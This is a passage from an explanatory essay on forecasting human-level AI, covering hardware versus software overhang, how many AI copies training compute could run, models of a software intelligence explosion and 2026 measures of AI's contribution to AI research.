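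The disagreement with Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is larger. He argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. He says the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's results predicted. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, benchmark tasks in one case and ordinary research work in the other. But he also expects slower progress. His data come from OpenAI and Google, whereas METR's report was about Anthropic, and the companies may have progressed at different speeds.

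Forecasts can also seem to conflict because they make different assumptions about deliberate slowdowns. The AI Futures Project has said since August that its dates apply only if development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments paused AI development for five years, those dates could pass without proving the project wrong about the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's question made no such assumption, so its panelists had to allow for a possible pause.

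### Rewriting the question

Nobody can resolve "When will human-level AI arrive?" without fixing the tasks, the people, the time and the price. A forecaster also needs to know whether the AI must be on sale and who will decide. One possible version is:

In what year will an organisation independent of AI developers first report that an AI system on public sale has met all of these conditions?

- The test consists of 2,000 desk tasks, 200 from each of ten groups of occupations in O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Each task takes a professional between an hour and a week.
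- One professional, chosen at random from people with at least three years in the occupation, also does each task, using only tools in ordinary use in 2025.
- Judges who don't know who did the work prefer the AI's version, or rate the two as equal, on at least 40 per cent of the tasks in every group.
- The AI takes no longer over any task than the professional did, on whatever hardware the seller provides.
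- The AI's total cost, including failed attempts and human checking, is no more than the professionals' total pay.

An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win only about half of its comparisons. If it had to win at least half in each of the ten groups, it would pass only about once in 600 tests, because it would usually fall short in some group by chance. With a 40 per cent threshold, it would pass about 98 per cent of the time, but an AI slightly worse than the professionals could pass too.

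The test is expensive but feasible. If the tasks took ten hours on average and professionals earned $120 an hour, paying them would cost $2.4 million. The organisation would also have to keep the tasks secret until the test, so that developers couldn't train systems on them.

The engineer program fails this test because it is too slow. An AI that matches the professionals but costs more than they do fails on price. It would pass a second version of the question without the price condition, about when AI will reach human level at any cost. Physical work needs a separate question, because otherwise a system could fail because it lacks a robot body.

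Forecasters should answer both versions and also give the chance that neither event happens before 2100. Someone who says 2032 without the price condition and 2034 with it expects the cost to take two years to fall. Another forecaster who says 2045 and 2047 agrees about that delay but expects AI to first be able to do the work 13 years later.

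## What happens next if hardware, or software, is the last piece to arrive?

Whether hardware or software arrives last affects how many copies of the first human-level AI can run at once. If a budget buys C units of compute and one copy of the best design needs R units to run at human speed, the budget can run C ÷ R copies. A single copy adds one worker to the economy, whereas a million copies would outnumber the staff of almost any company.

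### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument by Moravec, Vinge and others for expecting human-level AI before 2060. They argued that computers more powerful than the brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that someone would write the software within about twenty years after that.

The second step is the weaker one, because someone can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it. Sandberg (2010) noted in *Why early singularities are softer*, a talk summary, that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without an equally dramatic gain in machine intelligence. He thought AI might depend on a series of rare insights, each building on earlier results. Extra staff would then help little, since 10,000 people working for one year probably wouldn't achieve more than 1,000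 working for ten.

Shulman and Sandberg then considered what would follow the first human-level AI. If hardware is the last piece to arrive, researchers already have a suitable design and are waiting for a machine that can run it. They will run it as soon as anyone can afford to, so the first copy will take up nearly all the computing power its makers can buy. They will need more or better machines to run more copies.

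If software is the last piece, hardware passes the necessary level and keeps improving while researchers look for the design. When they find it, one copy needs only a small part of the hardware that already exists, so its owners can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. This surplus is called a hardware overhang.

Suppose hardware doubles every two years and the design arrives ten years after the first machine that could have run it. Hardware has then doubled five times, so the owner has 2⁵ = 32 times what one copy needs and can run 32 copies on the first day. The owner could instead try to speed up a single copy, but if only 99 per cent of its work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law limits the gain to about 24-fold. If hardware had been the last piece, the owner would have started with one copy and reached 32 ten years later.

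Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, and pessimists a late and sudden one. He considered a sudden transition more dangerous because few people would be prepared after decades of disappointing results, and whoever reached human-level AI first would have strong incentives to compromise on safety. He mentioned working harder on brain emulation as one remedy, in the hope that it would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience were the last piece to arrive, emulations would have a hardware overhang too.

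He also found it hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual transition. His view seems too strong, because it depends on the software arriving suddenly. If R falls in small steps, the first human-level system will appear when R has just reached the largest budget anyone has, and running one copy will use that whole budget, even if software was the last piece to arrive. A large overhang requires a sudden drop in R, such as a thousandfold cut from one missing insight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that recent gains in algorithmic efficiency have come mostly from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If that continues, a large overhang is less likely.

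The gradual case would also be much faster now than it looked in 2010. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to a third. The table shows how long it would take to go from one copy of the AI to 32 if these rates apply to running it.

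| What improves | Yearly growth in copies | Time from 1 copy to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, doubling every two years | 1.4-fold | 10 years |
| Hardware and spending, at recent rates | 3.75-fold | 2.6 years |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms, at recent rates | 11-fold | 1.4 years |

### How many copies could the training machines run?

A single copy that fills the largest available machine is a plausible start for an emulation, whose design comes from a brain scan. It is less plausible for a model that has to be trained, because training takes far more compute than running one copy. When training ends, the developer still has the machines. They can run

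copies = training compute ÷ (training time × FLOP/s per copy).

Suppose training takes 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines must perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the same machines can run roughly 12,000 copies at human speed. So even if hardware was the last piece to arrive, because nobody could afford the training run earlier, the developer starts with thousands of AI workers rather than a single slow one.

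The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power and memory each one needs. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, gives from 1.2 million copies down to about 120. The calculation also assumes that the copies share one set of stored connection strengths. If each had to keep its own 100 terabytes, 12,000 H100 chips would have room for only nine copies.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the machines needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, claimed that such machines could run several hundred million copies of the first human-level system for about a year each. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per copy, that would take about 10³¹ FLOP, or 100,000 times the training run in the example. He must have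 assumed either a much larger training run or copies that each needed much less computing power.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes Karnofsky and asks whether his claim would still hold if the first human-level systems were as expensive to run as o3 at its high setting. If each of the 12,000 copies needed 172 times as much compute to match a person, which is the ratio between o3's high and low settings, the machines could run only about 67 copies. At 1,000 times as much compute, they could run 12.

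Heavy test-time compute therefore recreates part of Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case, in which developers can run only a few expensive copies at first and must wait for more. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise predicts that it will reduce how many copies a developer can run at once and make the first human-level AI more expensive. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that the first human-level models would have less impact. But the shortage would be temporary. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a given task falls at least fourfold a year, which would offset a 1,000-fold increase in about five years.

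Developers can already run many copies of systems that aren't human-level. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. They compared the number of tokens that AIs process each day with the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. If a small change in design gave such systems their missing skills without greatly increasing the compute they need, the hardware for millions of human-level workers would already be in place.

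According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading companies. A developer with a profitable human-level system could try to rent it.

### Progress from software alone

Once AI can do AI research, it might keep improving without any new hardware, because better software lets the same machines run more researchers. Forethought illustrates this with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find:

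| How fast ideas get harder | Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Slowly | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the first case, progress slows down. In the second, it speeds up so much that all future doublings would take only eight months in total. No real system could do that, since software must eventually reach some limit.

Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of software takes

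2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer, and if r is 3, each takes 37 per cent less time. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Past human research gives a rough idea of r. For image recognition it was about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and for computer chess it was about 0.8. Neither figure shows what r would be on fixed hardware, because researchers had faster computers every year.

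Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates these ideas with compute held fixed. The simulation starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought's central guesses, all with wide ranges, are that software would at first improve 8 times as fast as it does now, that r would start at 1.2, and that training could become 10¹¹ times as efficient before software reached its limits.

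The simulation gives about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth would. Forethought describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

With the central guesses, most of the gain comes from the initial jump in speed. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so a year of software improving 8 times as fast would provide four years of overall progress, even without further acceleration. The later feedback is weaker because the simulation includes researchers getting in one another's way and a fixed supply of compute for experiments. With r at 1.2, each doubling therefore takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. The guess about the initial jump matters most,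 and it is very uncertain. Five AI researchers who considered the same kind of system estimated that overall progress would speed up by between 2-fold and 20-fold.

### Experiments and harder ideas

AI research also needs compute for testing ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AIs doing research would compete with their own experiments for the same machines. If experiments are the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than the best human researcher's, an AI company should run no copies of the AI.

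*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. If the 10²⁶ FLOP training run is likewise a tenth of a company's research compute for the year, the company's research machines average about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is enough to run 32,000 copies, but running them all would leave no compute for experiments.

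How serious this is depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. In Forethought's formula, it replaces them fairly well, so 900 times as much research labour produces about 15 times as much progress with no additional compute for experiments. If every new idea needed a test of a fixed size, the extra labour would achieve very little. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well one replaces the other was inconclusive.

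Forethought replies that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Forethought also expects AI researchers to design better tests and stop failed ones sooner. It accepts that new models may take months to train, but thinks this would probably delay rapid progress rather than prevent it, because more efficient training can also be faster.

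These replies are reasonable, but past software gains may have depended on growing hardware in another way. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that new algorithms have helped most in the largest training runs. In the extreme case they describe, a better algorithm is useless until the developer has enough training compute, so progress on fixed hardware would soon stop.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human intelligence depends on extraordinary growth assumptions, which need correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model of world population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

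Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, leaving the harder ones. Drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer hardware capacity kept doubling every two years, but semiconductor research became 18 times less productive.

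In the hardware example, however, r was about 5, well above 1. Hardware doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Keeping up that pace while productivity fell 18-fold took 18 times as much research effort, or just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of hardware for each doubling of effort. Progress can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, if each idea adds enough to the supply of researchers.

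Thorstad's warning about sustained growth is more convincing. Hardware researchers had a long series of improvements ahead of them in 1971, and nobody knows whether AI software researchers do now. Forethought partly accepts this by making r fall as software approaches its limits. With its central guesses, r drops below 1 after about a sixth of the possible doublings. Thorstad could be right that AI won't race far beyond human intelligence even if Forethought is right that several years of progress might fit into one.

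### What limited progress in 2026?

Recent growth rates don't show whether hardware or software will be the last piece to arrive. Together, the three rates that Genewein and colleagues give multiply to about 11-fold growth a year in effective compute. That would fall to 3.75-fold if algorithms stopped improving, or to 4.5-fold if spending on hardware stopped growing instead. Either would be a serious slowdown, but progress would continue.

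Spending may be the hardest of the three to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital, or the size of the economy, could limit the growth of compute. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. But Genewein and colleagues think AI development could keep up its pace until at least 2030 without running into a major obstacle.

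Meanwhile, AI companies report that AI is doing more of their research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these measures:

- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic said its engineers were merging about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
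- Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

The companies measured all of this themselves, and none of the figures shows how much faster research is going overall. An engineer who merges 8 times as much code doesn't necessarily make 8 times as many discoveries.

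Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI's contribution is large enough for progress to feed itself. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This happens when

a × b × c > 1,

where a is the return to research, b is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

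They estimate that a is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They estimate that c is about 6.5, so b has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Anthropic staff said in a survey that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They compare it with early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped and the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. The table shows this and other possible speedups spread over those 16 points.

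| Total speedup from AI | Gain per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of a METR survey of technical workers) | 2% |
| 2-fold (high end of the same survey) | 4% |
| 4-fold (Anthropic staff) | 9% |
| About 10-fold (hypothetical) | 15% |

Even the 4-fold figure falls short of 15 per cent, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was probably not yet self-sustaining. But they think the gain per point is increasing, and the value for the latest models could be higher than the average over 16 points.

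The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold. That would raise a to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 4-fold figure would exceed. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, since AI companies now use far more compute to run coding models. That would push the threshold back up.

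METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate doesn't answer the question either. A company can speed up because it has more chips and staff, or because AI gave it a single large boost, without that leading to further acceleration. Testing for self-sustaining acceleration would require measuring how much each improvement in AI adds to the next while chips and staff stay the same.

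Self-sustaining acceleration could also be limited to a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely in work that is easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. An AI could then improve its own software very quickly but still be worse than people at jobs where good data are scarce or success is hard to measure.
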